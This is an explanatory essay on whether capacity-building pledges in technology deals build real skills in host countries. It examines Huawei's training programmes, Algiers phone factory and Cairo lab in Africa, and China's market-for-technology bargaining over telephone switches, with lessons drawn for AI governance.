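# Do capacity-building pledges in technology deals deliver real capability? Telecoms, medicines, semiconductors and the lessons for AI

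## What these pledges promise and how to tell whether they were kept

A capacity-building pledge is a promise, within a technology deal or a treaty, to raise a country's own skills or productive ability. A government that buys a telephone network or lets a foreign drug company open a plant often asks the company to train local engineers, manufacture in the country or pass on the methods behind the product, and the company often agrees to some of this. The host country is the one that receives the technology, and the supplier is the foreign firm or state that provides it. Such pledges have accompanied deals in telecoms, medicines and semiconductors for decades. Similar offers now appear in proposals for governing AI, under which developing countries would get access to AI and help building skills in return for supporting common rules.

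The idea behind these pledges is at least as old as the Sussex Manifesto, a report that University of Sussex scholars wrote in 1970 for a United Nations advisory committee. It called on developing countries to improve and create technologies themselves instead of only choosing among ready-made foreign ones. It asked them to raise research spending from 0.2 to about 0.5 per cent of GDP within the decade, with aid from rich countries worth 0.05 per cent of the donors' national income. Almost forty years later, economist Martin Bell's *Innovation Capabilities and Directions of Development* (2009) judged that the world had met this challenge badly. It found that developing countries had built few such abilities, and that many of those they did build had little to do with the rest of their development.

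### What each side wants

Host governments seek jobs, exports, a stronger industrial base and political independence as well as technology, according to *Foreign Direct Investment and Performance Requirements* (2003), a study by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, of the conditions governments set for foreign investors. Technology transfer means passing on the knowledge, rights and practice that a country needs to make or change a technology, beyond the product itself. Much of the difficulty is in passing on know-how, the practical knowledge of how to make something work that patents and manuals leave out.

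A supplier wants a sale, a permit, a tax break or entry to a closed market. It also wants to stay ahead of its competitors, and a well-taught local partner may become one. Suppliers therefore often have the most reason to withhold the knowledge that hosts value most. UNCTAD concluded that firms are unlikely to transfer proprietary knowledge unless the transfer suits them. Sometimes it does, as when a supplier's equipment keeps breaking down and it benefits from having competent technicians nearby.

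*International Technology Transfer Policies* (Andrenelli, Gourdon and Moïsé, 2019), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, places government measures on a scale. A measure's place depends on how strongly it compels the foreign firm and how much control over its technology the firm loses. At the mild end, a government strengthens its own firms' ability to learn or tries to attract investors. Further along, it gives money to foreign firms that agree to share technology. At the harsh end, it requires foreign firms to share technology to enter the market. The paper acknowledges that the line between a free agreement and a forced one is sometimes blurred.

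Trade law has pushed host governments away from the harshest demands. World Trade Organization rules forbid them to require foreign factories to use local parts. Some regional and bilateral treaties also forbid them to demand technology as a condition of entry, but most of these treaties still let them demand it in return for a subsidy or another benefit. Hosts were doing this long before many of the treaties existed. UNCTAD cites a 1987 study of 682 investment projects whose owners had applied for insurance from a US government agency. Host governments had set requirements for 40 per cent of the projects, and almost two-thirds of those projects also received an incentive tied to the requirement. In practice, then, the same contract clause is often both a supplier's pledge and a host's condition.

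### The usual forms

Training is the simplest pledge to write down. The supplier runs courses, pays for a college programme or takes local engineers to its plants in its own country. Local production ranges from full manufacture to kit assembly, in which workers put together a product from imported parts. A joint venture is a company that a foreign firm and a local firm own together, and the host country hopes the local partner will learn by working inside it.

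A licence lets a local firm use the supplier's patents or designs for a fee. It is much more valuable when the supplier also shares know-how by sending engineers, providing process data and answering questions. Andrenelli and colleagues found that licences and research collaborations were the most common direct channels of technology transfer among 93 multinational companies in high-technology industries. A supplier may also promise a research centre in the host country, or only a plan for transferring technology. Nigeria required oil and gas firms to submit such a plan every year, according to *Everyone's Doing It*, a review of such requirements by IISD, a sustainable-development institute.

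Treaty promises differ from all of these because states make them. In the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, for example, rich members promised to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the poorest members. A state that signs such a promise does not own most of the technology involved.

### Four levels of capability

Hosts that "receive technology" can end up with very different abilities to use it, so development economists have built scales of capability. Sanjaya Lall's version, in the United Nations University's *Firm-level technological capabilities (FTC)*, is a grid. Its columns are a firm's tasks, such as choosing equipment, running a process, improving a product and dealing with local suppliers. Its rows are levels of difficulty: routine work learned by experience, adaptive work that requires a search for better methods, and innovative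 work based on research.

Bell instead makes a single distinction, between production capability, the ability to keep making things with a given technology, and innovation capability, the ability to change that technology or create a new one. Linsu Kim, who studied South Korea's industrial rise, added a sequence, which Liu (2007) summarises in *Path-following or Leapfrogging in Catching-up*. Korean firms first acquired mature foreign technology and learned to produce with it, then developed processes and designed products, and took up substantial research only at the end.

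Put together, these scales give four levels, which the table illustrates with a coal-fired power station.

| Level | What the host can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operating and maintaining | Run bought equipment and keep it working | Local staff run the station and replace worn parts on schedule |
| Producing | Make the product to someone else's design | A local works builds boilers from foreign drawings |
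| Adapting | Change the product or process to suit local needs or cut costs | Local engineers alter the boilers to burn local coal |
| Designing | Create a new product or process | A local team develops a cleaner kind of station |

Bell classes operating and producing as production capability, and adapting and designing as innovation capability. The step up to adapting matters a great deal and does not require a laboratory. Bell's example is the Korean steelmaker Posco, which had about 400 engineers work for several years on designing a new smelting process to replace the blast furnace. Posco's engineers and shop-floor workers also steadily made small improvements to its existing furnaces. Bell counts those improvements as innovation too, though buying another identical furnace would not count.

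Lall warned against reading his grid as a fixed sequence, since firms and technologies take different routes through it. A company can, for example, design a product and pay another company to make it. The levels are better for measuring where a host stands than for predicting where it will go next. Modern equipment alone does not raise a host's level. Liu reports that Martin Bell and Keith Pavitt made this point in 1993, when they argued that putting up large plants with foreign technology and foreign help does not build technological capability.

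### Absorptive capacity

Some firms learn much more than others from the same equipment, partly because they differ in absorptive capacity. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined this in 1990 as a firm's ability to see the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. Its two elements are what the firm already knows and how hard it works at learning. People also apply the term to countries, where it depends on schooling, technical skills and research.

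In the United Nations University text, Lall argues that the receiver has to do so much because a good part of any technology is tacit, meaning that people know it from practice and cannot fully write it down. A firm that receives it therefore needs money, skill and time to reach the point where the supplier started. In Lall's view, foreign investment transfers the results of innovation efficiently, but the process of innovating much less so. A country could have many modern foreign-owned factories and still only be able to operate them.

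The case study *Learning by decomposition and recombination in technological catching-up* describes a firm in Hangzhou, China, that absorbed the technology it bought. The firm makes air separators, the plants that supply steelworks with oxygen. In 1954 its engineers studied an imported Soviet unit closely enough to draw up blueprints. The firm sent staff to the Soviet Union to learn from 1957, completed its first unit of that type in 1958, and built a more advanced one ten years later. It did not license a complete set of technology until 1978–80, when the German company Linde supplied know-how in design, manufacturing and production management. By the end of 1982 the firm had designed a newer generation itself, at roughly the level foreign leaders had reached a few years earlier.

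Linde could have pointed to that result with pride, but more than two decades of learning came before the licence. One firm's history cannot show how much the licence and the earlier learning each contributed, though it fits a wider pattern. UNCTAD reports from a study of 33 host countries that American companies sent more technology to their affiliates where education levels were higher and competition was stiffer. A firm far behind the leaders has more to learn but may know too little to learn it. The Hangzhou study argues that outside experts can fill part of that gap in knowledge early on, as the Soviet ones did, so a weak start need not rule a host out.

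### Outputs, outcomes and the counterfactual

Outputs are what the supplier or the host did, such as training people, opening plants or signing licences, while outcomes are what the host can now do. Press releases about pledges mostly report outputs because they are easy to count at the time.

India offers a good example of a pledge that specified outputs but not the capability they were meant to build. From 1986 the government could require a firm either to set up its own research facilities within two years of approval or to sign a long-term consultancy agreement with an Indian research institute. The aim was to help firms absorb and adapt imported technology. According to UNCTAD, the demands were minimal, such as opening a centre or reaching a research intensity of 1 per cent, and officials did not monitor them systematically. A firm could comply fully without anyone finding out whether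 it had adapted the technology. UNCTAD adds that technology transfer is hard to measure objectively, which makes such requirements hard to enforce.

Even a real outcome may have happened without the pledge. The pledge's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. Malaysia tied incentives for foreign investors to exports, and later won about 10 per cent of the world market in electronic components. But the foreign electronics companies had come to Malaysia from the outset mainly to supply regional and world markets. UNCTAD observes that exports might have grown without the requirement.

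The same problem arises outside Malaysia. A 1985 survey of 74 foreign investment projects found that 38 faced trade-related requirements, but it could not determine how well the requirements had worked, because some were not binding and often nobody knew what the firm would have done without them. Checking again after an obligation ends partly addresses this problem. Some foreign firms in India, for instance, kept exporting after their export obligations expired, which suggests that the obligations had led them to a business worth keeping.

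### An invented phone factory

Suppose a supplier and a host government agree on a factory for mobile phones. All the figures here are invented. Each phone sells for $200, and the supplier ships in the parts as a kit that costs $180. The supplier also trains 1,000 local people to install the parts and close the case. The local share of value is the price minus the imported inputs, divided by the price:

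(200 − 180) ÷ 200 = 0.10, or 10 per cent.

That is the maximum, because the $20 has to cover wages, rent, electricity, the shop's margin and the supplier's profit. If $8 of it leaves the country as profit, $12 stays, which is 6 per cent.

The host has reached the level of operating and maintaining. Its workers assemble finished phones on someone else's line from someone else's parts, and the line stops if the kits stop arriving. A minister could still call this production. If local firms then make the casing, battery and charger, which account for $40 of the kit, imports fall to $140 a phone, the local share rises to 30 per cent, and the host is producing part of the phone.

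The host's capability can also grow without raising its share of value. If local engineers rework the antenna for villages with a weak signal, the host has begun adapting, but its share stays at 10 per cent. The share can also rise without anyone learning anything, since it doubles to 20 per cent if the shop raises the price to $225.

For the training, the output is 1,000 trained people. The outcome is how many of them use the skill at work. Suppose 400 do two years later. If 250 of those would have found such work anyway, perhaps in repair shops, the pledge accounts for 150. The supplier might also have built the factory without the pledge. Suppose the host charges a duty of $25 on every finished phone and none on kits, and assembling a phone there costs the supplier $10 more than at home. The supplier then saves $15 a phone by opening the factory, with or without a pledge.

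### Three views of what pledges achieve

Sceptics think pledges mostly serve the supplier, helping it win contracts and goodwill at little cost, while the host gets something like the invented factory. They can cite Huawei's phone plant in Algeria. Others hold that hard bargaining makes pledges work, as when China's market-for-technology policy let foreign firms sell in the country only if they shared technology with local partners. Followers of Lall would say the outcome depends mainly on the host's own effort, so the same pledge can succeed in one country and fail in another.

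We can test all three views in any industry by asking which level of capability the host reached, whether it lasted after the supplier's money or obligation ended, and whether the host would have gained it without the pledge.

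## Huawei in North Africa and the case that pledges serve the supplier

Sceptics base their case on suppliers' incentives, and Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment and phones, is a good test of it. Huawei has opened training centres, university academies, a laboratory and a phone factory in Africa. Researchers have since interviewed people in Algeria, Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria who worked on these projects, learned from them, bought from Huawei or competed with it.

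### The argument from supplier incentives

A technology company profits by being ahead. Telephone operators, for example, pay Huawei for network equipment because they cannot make it themselves. Staying ahead is expensive, and a company that spends heavily on research wants to charge for the results. The political economist Tin Hinane El Kadi (2022), in *How Huawei's Localization in North Africa Delivered Mixed Returns*, puts Huawei's research spending in 2020 at 141.9 billion yuan, or about $22 billion.

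Teaching can erode a supplier's lead, both by creating competitors and by enabling operators to repair their own networks instead of paying for repairs. It can also help sales, because operators need staff who can run the equipment they buy. A supplier therefore gains from teaching a host to operate and maintain its products, but risks losing from teaching it to produce or design them. Teaching a host to adapt them falls somewhere between. A local firm that writes software to run on Huawei's equipment makes the equipment more attractive, while one that learns to alter the equipment itself may one day do without Huawei.

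Governments can see outputs at once. Finding out what trainees can now do takes money and time, and the answer may come after the minister who made the deal has left office.

The supplier therefore does best by offering activity that the host can see and keeping back the knowledge that a competitor could use. It can do this without acting in bad faith. The courses can be good and the factory can make working phones, and the host can still end up able only to operate and maintain the technology.

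If the argument is right, courses will mostly teach people to run the supplier's own products, local plants will do only the last steps of production, and research will stay in the supplier's home country or in other advanced economies. The argument also implies that suppliers of every nationality will behave in much the same way. It would count strongly against the argument if many trained people went on to design or manufacture products for local firms.

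### El Kadi's interviews

El Kadi began interviewing people in Algeria and Egypt in autumn 2021, published the first findings the next spring, and continued the fieldwork until July 2024. *Unpacking China's Digital Ascent in the Global South* (El Kadi, 2025) draws on 107 interviews. Of these, 25 were with current or former engineers and managers of Huawei and ZTE, a smaller Chinese competitor, 18 with the two companies' local subcontractors, suppliers and customers, and 16 with students and instructors on the two companies' courses. The others were 21 with experts and researchers, 14 with staff of the Western suppliers Ericsson, Nokia and Cisco, and 13 with policymakers.

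El Kadi had worked in Huawei's Algiers office and knew first-hand how the company trains its local staff. El Kadi found the first interviewees mainly through industry contacts, then asked them to suggest others. This gave access to people who might not have talked to a stranger, but it also made the sample dependent on the interviewees' personal connections. El Kadi included the Western suppliers to avoid blaming one Chinese company for the habits of a whole industry.

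The main limit of El Kadi's method is that interviews show what people think a course taught them, whoever is interviewed, and El Kadi did not test anyone's skills. Huawei's contracts with the two governments are also hard to obtain, so outsiders cannot easily compare what the company agreed to do with what it did.

### The Algiers phone factory

Algeria depends largely on oil and gas exports, and the 2014 crash in commodity prices badly damaged its public finances. In 2018 the government banned imports of 900 products, including mobile phones, and pressed manufacturers to produce in the country. Samsung had already announced a plant in December 2017, with a capacity of 1.5 million phones a year and an estimated 400 direct jobs. According to El Kadi, Huawei followed because it feared losing customers to Samsung. In January 2019 it opened a factory on the eastern outskirts of Algiers with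 an Algerian partner, AFGO-Tech.

The plant could make 15,000 phones a month at first and 30,000 later, about a quarter of Samsung's capacity. About 140 Algerians worked there, 12 of them engineers whom Huawei had trained in Shenzhen, its home city. Chinese specialists supervised the line during the first months. At the opening, Huawei's representatives said the plant would bring cutting-edge technology and production expertise to Algeria.

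Every phone arrived from China as a kit, either partly assembled or in loose parts, and workers in Algiers finished assembling it. Experts El Kadi interviewed doubted that anyone could learn much about manufacturing this way. Algerian officials called the practice "fictitious production" and "disguised import", and in January 2021 the government banned the kits too. The line stopped, and the workers, who had contracts with AFGO-Tech, were laid off indefinitely. The line was still idle when El Kadi published again in 2025.

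Huawei's share of the Algerian phone market rose while the plant ran, from about 6 per cent in December 2018, just before the opening, to a peak of 12.3 per cent in August 2020. The factory does not explain all of this gain, since the import ban would also have hurt any competitor without a local plant. But one of the companies that lost market share was Condor, an Algerian brand, which is a poor result for a policy meant to build up Algerian industry.

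Workers at the plant never learned more than operation and maintenance, and even that ended when the kits stopped arriving. Algeria's pressure still clearly changed what Huawei did, because without the ban the company could have kept shipping finished phones. The problem was that the ban covered finished phones but not kits, so the cheapest way for a manufacturer to comply was also the one that taught workers the least.

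The kit ban exposed the plant's complete dependence on imports, which is evidence that it was not moving towards local production. A factory on that path would have had a few local parts or suppliers to fall back on, even after two years. Two years is still a short time, and a kit line could in principle start a longer process of learning. The air-separator firm in Hangzhou spent more than two decades learning before it bought its German licence.

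Algeria complicates the claim that hosts cannot see outcomes, since its officials did see this one. Perhaps they noticed because kits pass through customs and use up foreign currency, which the government was counting closely. Customs has no similar record of a training course that fails to teach much.

### The Cairo OpenLab

Egypt's government wanted research more than assembly, and its digital strategy, ICT 2030, aimed to make the country a regional centre for innovation. In 2017, a few months after the government adopted the strategy, Huawei opened an OpenLab in the Smart Village, a technology park in Cairo. The lab covers 400 square metres and was then one of eight OpenLabs worldwide. Huawei's partners and customers can use it to develop applications for Egypt and its neighbours.

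Huawei says the lab concentrates on applications for public safety, city management, digital government and education. El Kadi found no plans for research there on AI, sensors or connected devices. Huawei does that kind of research elsewhere, including at a centre it opened in France in 2020. Tugendhat (2020), in *How Huawei Succeeds in Africa*, counted 14 Huawei research centres worldwide, none of them in Africa. In 2016 the press reported a $6 million innovation centre at the University of Lagos, but construction never began.

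Tugendhat suspected that the Cairo lab had gone the same way, but El Kadi interviewed an Egyptian engineer who was working there in March 2022, so the lab does exist. It may build more advanced capability than the phone factory did. Bell's scale counts adapting a technology to local needs as innovation, so an Egyptian team that builds a working traffic or school system on Huawei's equipment would qualify. Such work also benefits Huawei, because each good application gives customers a reason to buy the equipment it runs on, and the company learns what Egyptian customers want.

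Neither of El Kadi's studies gives the number of applications that Egyptian firms have built at the lab. It would also help to know whether those firms could do similar work on a competitor's equipment. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether the lab is starting to build local capability or mainly promotes Huawei's products. Huawei's executives named the size of Egypt's population and the quality of its universities among their reasons for choosing Cairo, so the lab might have gone there without any government strategy.

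### Certificates and the competition with Cisco

Huawei's university academies reach far more people than the factory or the lab. They teach students to use the company's technology and prepare them for its certificates. In Algeria, a 2021 agreement with the higher-education ministry led to five laboratories at leading universities, and Huawei says it trains more than 3,000 young Algerians a year. Its academies in Egypt date from 2013. In 2019 it agreed with three Egyptian ministries on a larger programme, the ICT Talent Bank, with a target of 100 academies, 200 trained instructors, 1,200 trained engineers and 4,000 certified people.

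The academies also help Huawei compete with Cisco, the American company whose certificates engineers have long regarded as the best. Huawei gives expensive simulation equipment to universities that certify many students in its technology, and it discounts the certification fees. Engineers told El Kadi that a Cisco certificate costs between $200 and $600 and a Huawei one between $100 and $500. During the pandemic Cisco halved its fees and Huawei waived its own, and many of the students interviewed then chose Huawei.

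A certificate shows that its holder can use and maintain Huawei's products. Graduates went to work for mobile operators, equipment makers or the local companies that sell and install equipment for governments and large firms. These jobs matter in a region where 24.4 per cent of young people were out of work in 2023. But subcontractors in Algeria said their training covered only installing and maintaining Huawei's products. Huawei staff in both countries described much the same focus and said senior posts were closed to local people. El Kadi concluded that the programmes did little to help local firms move into more advanced work.

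Certifying more engineers also helps Huawei win customers, because operators know they can find staff to run its equipment. A spokesperson told Tugendhat that Huawei trains students "in the hope that they might become future customers", and added that Cisco does the same. But the skills may transfer between suppliers. Two lecturers and an equipment seller in Kenya said that Huawei could easily retrain Cisco technicians because the two companies' technologies are so alike, so Huawei technicians should be just as easy to retrain on Cisco equipment.

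Huawei set up an academy at Strathmore University in Nairobi in 2013, but it ran for only about a year. When Tugendhat visited in June 2018, Huawei's branding still covered the walls and chairs, but the university was using the room for IT support.

### What a trainee count contains

Huawei's published figures for this training are large but hard to interpret, because what counts as training varies widely. *Do Huawei's Training Programs and Centers Transfer Skills to Africa?* (Tsui, 2016) cites the company's claim to train 12,000 African students a year. One Nigerian programme began with three days of basic computing for 1,000 young women, 200 of whom went on to study for a certificate. A 2015 course took 15 Egyptian students to Shenzhen for two weeks.

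Data on what happened to trainees are much harder to find. The best figure in Tsui's paper comes from another researcher's study of Kenya, where Huawei trained 209 students in 2012 and employed five of them (2.4 per cent) by the end of the year. Tsui listed whether the others found good jobs elsewhere among the questions that still needed research, along with whether trainees ever reached management or research posts. Huawei's staff in Kenya could not easily have answered the first question either. They told Tugendhat that their Nairobi centre had trained roughly 1,000 people in 2017 with four lecturers, and that they kept no digital records of who those people were.

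The numbers have since grown. *Huawei to train additional 150 000 people in sub-Saharan Africa by 2027* (Odendaal, 2024) reports that Huawei trained more than 120,000 people in the region in 26 months under a programme called Leap, which includes courses, skills competitions and work with government departments. Huawei then set a target of another 150,000 over three years. That works out at about 4,200 people a month, slightly fewer than the 4,600 a month it had already trained. The target covers the number of people trained, but not how many of them find technical work, keep it or move on to something harder.

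Host countries also often frame their requests as numbers of people to be trained. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reports that Idris Bugaje, head of the country's board for technical education, praised Huawei's impact and urged it to triple the training places it gives Nigeria. Huawei could triple those places without showing what earlier trainees went on to do.

### More favourable evidence from Nigeria, and a reply from Kenya

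Agbebi's doctoral dissertation, *China-Africa Economic Engagement*, gives a more favourable account of Huawei, based on 29 interviews in Nigeria with Huawei managers, trainers, current and former employees, course participants, scholarship holders and government officials. Huawei had more than 1,000 employees in the country, 70 per cent of them local, and worked with over 500 local partners. Agbebi found that the company trained its staff regularly and taught its suppliers and customers too. Knowledge also spread when employees changed jobs.

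Agbebi gives the Nigerian government part of the credit. The government ran training programmes jointly with Huawei, and its local-content policy asks foreign companies for plans to create jobs, hire local engineers and develop skills. Agbebi largely agrees with the sceptics about Huawei's motives, attributing its efforts to business strategy, a wish for good publicity and a need for political capital.

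In *Connection issues*, Tugendhat (2021) studied Nigeria as well as Kenya and was less impressed. The paper draws on 41 interviews from the summer of 2018 and follow-up interviews by phone. Operators that bought equipment typically got one to three weeks of training for their staff, and had to pay for anything more advanced. Subcontractors learned to install equipment, find faults and work safely. Tugendhat concluded that Huawei's investments offered no significant chance of knowledge transfer that could upgrade either country's telecoms industry, partly because of obstacles inside the host countries and partly because Huawei limits what it will share.

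Agbebi and Tugendhat disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Agbebi asked whether Huawei was adding to people's skills and found that it was. Tugendhat asked whether those skills could improve a whole industry and saw little sign of it. Their choice of interviewees may also matter, because everyone Agbebi interviewed had a connection to Huawei or the government, while Tugendhat also spoke to competitors, independent sellers and university lecturers.

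The most awkward evidence for sceptics is that Huawei has trained local firms without any pledge to do so. Operators in Kenya and Nigeria increasingly pay companies such as Huawei to run their networks, and Huawei passes much of that work to local firms, which it has to train. Economists call knowledge that reaches other firms without being sold to them a spillover, and suppliers would rather prevent it. In 2018 Huawei's Kenyan office estimated that about 2,200 people worked for it through local subcontractors, which it had paid $40 million in 2016. Safaricom, Kenya's largest operator, had tried to hire such subcontractors directly, but became more cautious after a fatal accident in 2017. A Nigerian engineer at Huawei predicted that many more would bypass Huawei within three to five years.

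Staff also move from Huawei into government. John Tanui joined Huawei's Kenyan office as a junior employee, became its deputy chief executive and left in 2015 to run Konza Technopolis, the government's planned technology city. In 2016, by Huawei's count, 65 employees left the Kenyan office, 30 of them for the government.

Some of the other examples are weaker than they look. The founders of Kilimall, an online retailer that former Huawei staff started in Nairobi, came from China. American Tower Corporation, which took over part of Huawei's work for one Nigerian operator, was already a large international company. A professor in Nairobi complained that the best engineers move among Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia and Cisco because local firms cannot match their salaries. Most of the local engineers Tugendhat interviewed had done so. If the subcontractors do win contracts of their own, they will still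 be installing and maintaining networks. That would bring local firms valuable income and independence, but would not move them into producing or designing the equipment.

### Western suppliers do much the same

Some of the complaints about Huawei apply to its whole industry. Kenyan and Nigerian engineers at Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei all told Tugendhat that research was done in the companies' home countries, and some of the Kenyans thought this was deliberate. Engineers at Huawei and Nokia described the same training formula, with 70 per cent of learning on the job, 20 per cent online and 10 per cent in class. El Kadi heard similar accounts from competitors' staff in Algeria and Egypt.

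What differences there are mostly favour Huawei. It appeared to train more young people than Ericsson or Nokia, and it required employees to pass a technical exam every year, while Nokia only encouraged them to take one. Cisco earns money from its courses and exams, while Huawei subsidises training for technicians who already sell Cisco products and sends one of its own engineers to help them win contracts. But several engineers who had left Huawei for Ericsson or Nokia said that local staff found it harder to reach the top jobs at Huawei.

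This is a good defence against the charge that Huawei is unusually grasping, but it does little to answer the argument from incentives, which concerns suppliers in general. If companies from China, Sweden, Finland and the United States all teach people to run their products and keep their research elsewhere, a shared commercial interest explains it better than anything about China. A host country would then gain little by changing supplier. It might gain more by making suppliers compete, since Huawei offers free certificates in good part because Cisco had a head start, but so far that competition has mostly produced more training of the same kind.

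### Cheap networks

El Kadi and Tugendhat judge Huawei by whether it raised its hosts' capability, but a government may reasonably care more about getting people connected. Some analysts estimate that Huawei's equipment is about 30 per cent cheaper than its competitors', though estimates vary widely by type of equipment. Chinese state banks also lend customers the money to buy it. In 2018 Huawei helped Telecom Egypt get a $200 million loan for its 4G network. For a country short of cash, such financing could be more useful than a research laboratory.

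A telecoms network also supports skills and businesses unrelated to building networks. Huawei manages the software behind M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile payment system, and young engineers in Kenya and Nigeria have started companies that write apps. A country can benefit from telecoms without making routers, much as it can benefit from aviation without making aircraft. Small Kenyan firms did make telephone handsets and routers until the early 2000s, when costly imported materials, unreliable electricity and competition from several foreign suppliers, not just Huawei, forced them to stop.

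This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks Huawei's customers made a bad bargain, but a weaker defence of the pledges themselves. The low price and the loan come with the sale, so a host country that would have bought the network anyway gains from the pledge only what the training adds.

Huawei may gain more from its pledges than the host country does. ZTE also had large credit lines from Chinese state banks but has done far less well in Africa, so Tugendhat argued that cheap finance alone cannot explain Huawei's success and that training is part of the explanation. A Kenyan engineer at Ericsson thought Huawei's social programmes had helped give it some of the strongest government relations in the industry. In March 2024, Algeria's president ordered that Huawei build a large national data centre without an open tender, citing urgency. No one has shown that Huawei's academies helped it win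 that contract, but according to the incentives argument, suppliers fund such programmes to gain this kind of goodwill.

The interviews also show that host governments asked for rather little. Officials in Kenya and Nigeria told Tugendhat that their governments had no firm policies requiring foreign companies to transfer technology, because they feared scaring investors away. SAIS-CARI (2020), a policy brief by Tugendhat for Johns Hopkins University's China-Africa research programme, advised the governments to use market access as leverage, and the 2021 article suggested that both underestimate how much leverage they have. China had used its own market in this way with foreign suppliers, and Huawei was among the companies that flourished as a result.

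## Telephone switches in China and the case that hard bargaining works

Supporters of hard bargaining can accept most of what sceptics say about suppliers, including that a company would rather sell finished equipment than share its methods. But the company would also rather teach than lose a very large market to a competitor, and a government that controls entry to that market can force the choice. China did this with telephone switches, the machines that connect calls. In 1982 it imported all its digital switches. By 2000 it imported none, and Chinese companies supplied 43 per cent of the market.

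### A country short of telephones

Operators connected calls by hand in the oldest telephone exchanges, and later exchanges used moving mechanical parts. A digital switch is closer to a computer, with software that sets up each call and that engineers can reprogram to add features. Buyers measure a switch by the number of telephone lines it serves and compare prices per line.

Tan (2003), in *Telecommunications, Technology and China's Modernization*, estimates that China had 0.3 telephones per 100 people in 1980. Most belonged to officials and factory managers. The government made economic growth its priority from 1978, and a market economy could not run without phones. In the 1990s the network grew by more than 10 million lines a year on average, and by 2001 China had 25.9 telephones per 100 people.

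Chinese factories could not supply the switches for this. In the early 1980s they made only ordinary telephone sets and some parts, according to Liu. The country's first digital switch, an F-150 from the Japanese company Fujitsu, went to Fujian province at the end of 1982.

### Trading the market for technology

A 1979 law allowed foreign companies to form joint ventures with Chinese ones, with government approval, and required the foreign partner to bring advanced technology and equipment. In the early 1980s officials began to link equipment orders to the creation of joint ventures, an approach that Tan calls "combining technology transfer with trade". From 1987 they tried to pick the best partners for each type of product and to limit the number of joint ventures. This was the origin of the market-for-technology policy.

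The policy put pressure on suppliers partly because they feared losing the market to one another. Alcatel and Siemens were the first to make switches in China with local partners, and NEC, Lucent, Nortel and Ericsson followed out of that fear. The limit on the number of suppliers turned out to be loose, since seven large ones eventually got in, but none of them could have counted on that.

The first and most important of these ventures was Shanghai Bell, set up in 1984 after long negotiations between the Chinese and Belgian governments. According to Emiroğlu's *Catch-up with Generative State*, the industrial arm of China's Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications held 60 per cent of the shares, Bell Telephone Manufacturing of Belgium held 32 per cent and the Belgian government held 8 per cent. The ministry also ran the telephone network, so it was the main customer for the company's switches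 as well as its majority owner.

Few host governments have bargained from such a strong position, and the ministry used it to ask for more than an assembly line. The Chinese side demanded that Shanghai Bell make large-scale chips in China, and the venture set up a separate company with its Belgian parent to make them. The ministry also asked Shanghai Bell to do joint research with Chinese organisations. Industrial ministries sent engineers from other parts of the industry to train there, and many later took better-paid jobs at Chinese competitors.

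By 1998 Shanghai Bell had made 33 million lines, about a quarter of all the switches sold in China. Smith-Gillespie (2001), in *Building China's High-Tech Telecom Equipment Industry*, reports that by then 74 per cent of the components and 90 per cent of the software development were local. Shanghai Bell also had to adapt its Belgian switch, the System 12, to the Chinese network. Chinese software engineers did 80 per cent of this work because they knew local needs better than their foreign colleagues. The workers at Huawei's phone plant in Algiers never came close to adapting a technology in this way.

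### A cheaper switch for the countryside

A research institute under the ministry finished its own digital switch in 1986, but the switch failed commercially. In 1989 the ministry's industrial arm tried again, signing a contract with a People's Liberation Army engineering institute in Zhengzhou. A state telephone factory in Luoyang joined the project. The industrial arm already knew the basic technology from its stake in Shanghai Bell. The chief engineer, Wu, had years of experience with Fujitsu's F-150 and had worked on computers.

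Wu's background helped because foreign suppliers had designed their switches before computers had matured. Fujitsu's switch relied on central control, while the System 12 spread control among many processors. Wu's team combined the strengths of both with newer ideas from computer design. In November 1991 the team completed the HJD-04, which had up to 32 identical modules that worked independently.

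The HJD-04 went on sale in 1992 at about $100 a line, when imported and joint-venture switches cost about $170 to $200. On 10 million lines, roughly a year's growth in the network, the difference would be $700 million to $1 billion. The HJD-04 was a small system that suited counties and towns. Foreign suppliers had concentrated on the cities, and few rural customers could afford their prices.

The HJD-04 team also advised other Chinese companies, including Huawei and ZTE. ZTE launched a rural switch in 1993 and won 13 per cent of the rural market that year. Huawei received network licences for a small switch in 1994 and a large one in 1995. Both companies began in small towns and counties, leaving the cities to the joint ventures. They also sold equipment that let different makes of switch work together, a need peculiar to China because it had bought from nearly every major supplier in the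 world.

Tan used ministry data, suppliers' annual reports and some estimates to work out who supplied the switches for telephone exchanges.

| Share of the Chinese market | 1982 | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imports | 100% | 89% | 54% | 5% | 0% |
| Joint ventures | 0% | 11% | 36% | 63% | 57% |
| Chinese suppliers | 0% | 0% | 10% | 32% | 43% |

Joint ventures took most of the share that imports lost early on. After 1992, Chinese suppliers gained 33 percentage points and joint ventures gained 21. Sales figures in Smith-Gillespie's thesis show a similar shift, with the four main Chinese companies' share of new lines shipped rising from 21 per cent in 1996 to 41 per cent in 1998.

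This is a much better record than Huawei's in Africa. Chinese engineers went from installing foreign switches to designing their own in about a decade. Chinese companies also did well in markets where their government could not demand anything on their behalf, and by 2005 Huawei made about 60 per cent of its sales abroad. China does very well on both the level of capability it reached and whether that capability lasted. It is much harder to say how much of this came from the bargaining.

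### How much of it came from bargaining?

Mu and Lee (2005), in *Knowledge diffusion, market segmentation and technological catch-up*, credit China's catch-up to the market-for-technology policy, the spread of knowledge from Shanghai Bell to the HJD-04 team and Huawei, and the government's promotion of the industry. Liu accepts much of this but calls the direct effect of the joint ventures "debatable". Liu argues that the foreign partner often dominated the board and held back key technology, while the Chinese partner, usually a state-owned company, had little incentive to acquire it. Liu also notes that China used a very similar strategy for cars without similar success.

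The dates support Liu. Of the seven main joint ventures that made switches, only Shanghai Bell was in production when Wu's team finished the HJD-04. The others started between 1992 and 1995, so the team cannot have learned from their production lines. Wu had also learned from the F-150, which China had simply bought. The demands on Shanghai Bell could still have mattered a great deal, because they gave the ministry's engineers access to the second design that the HJD-04 borrowed from.

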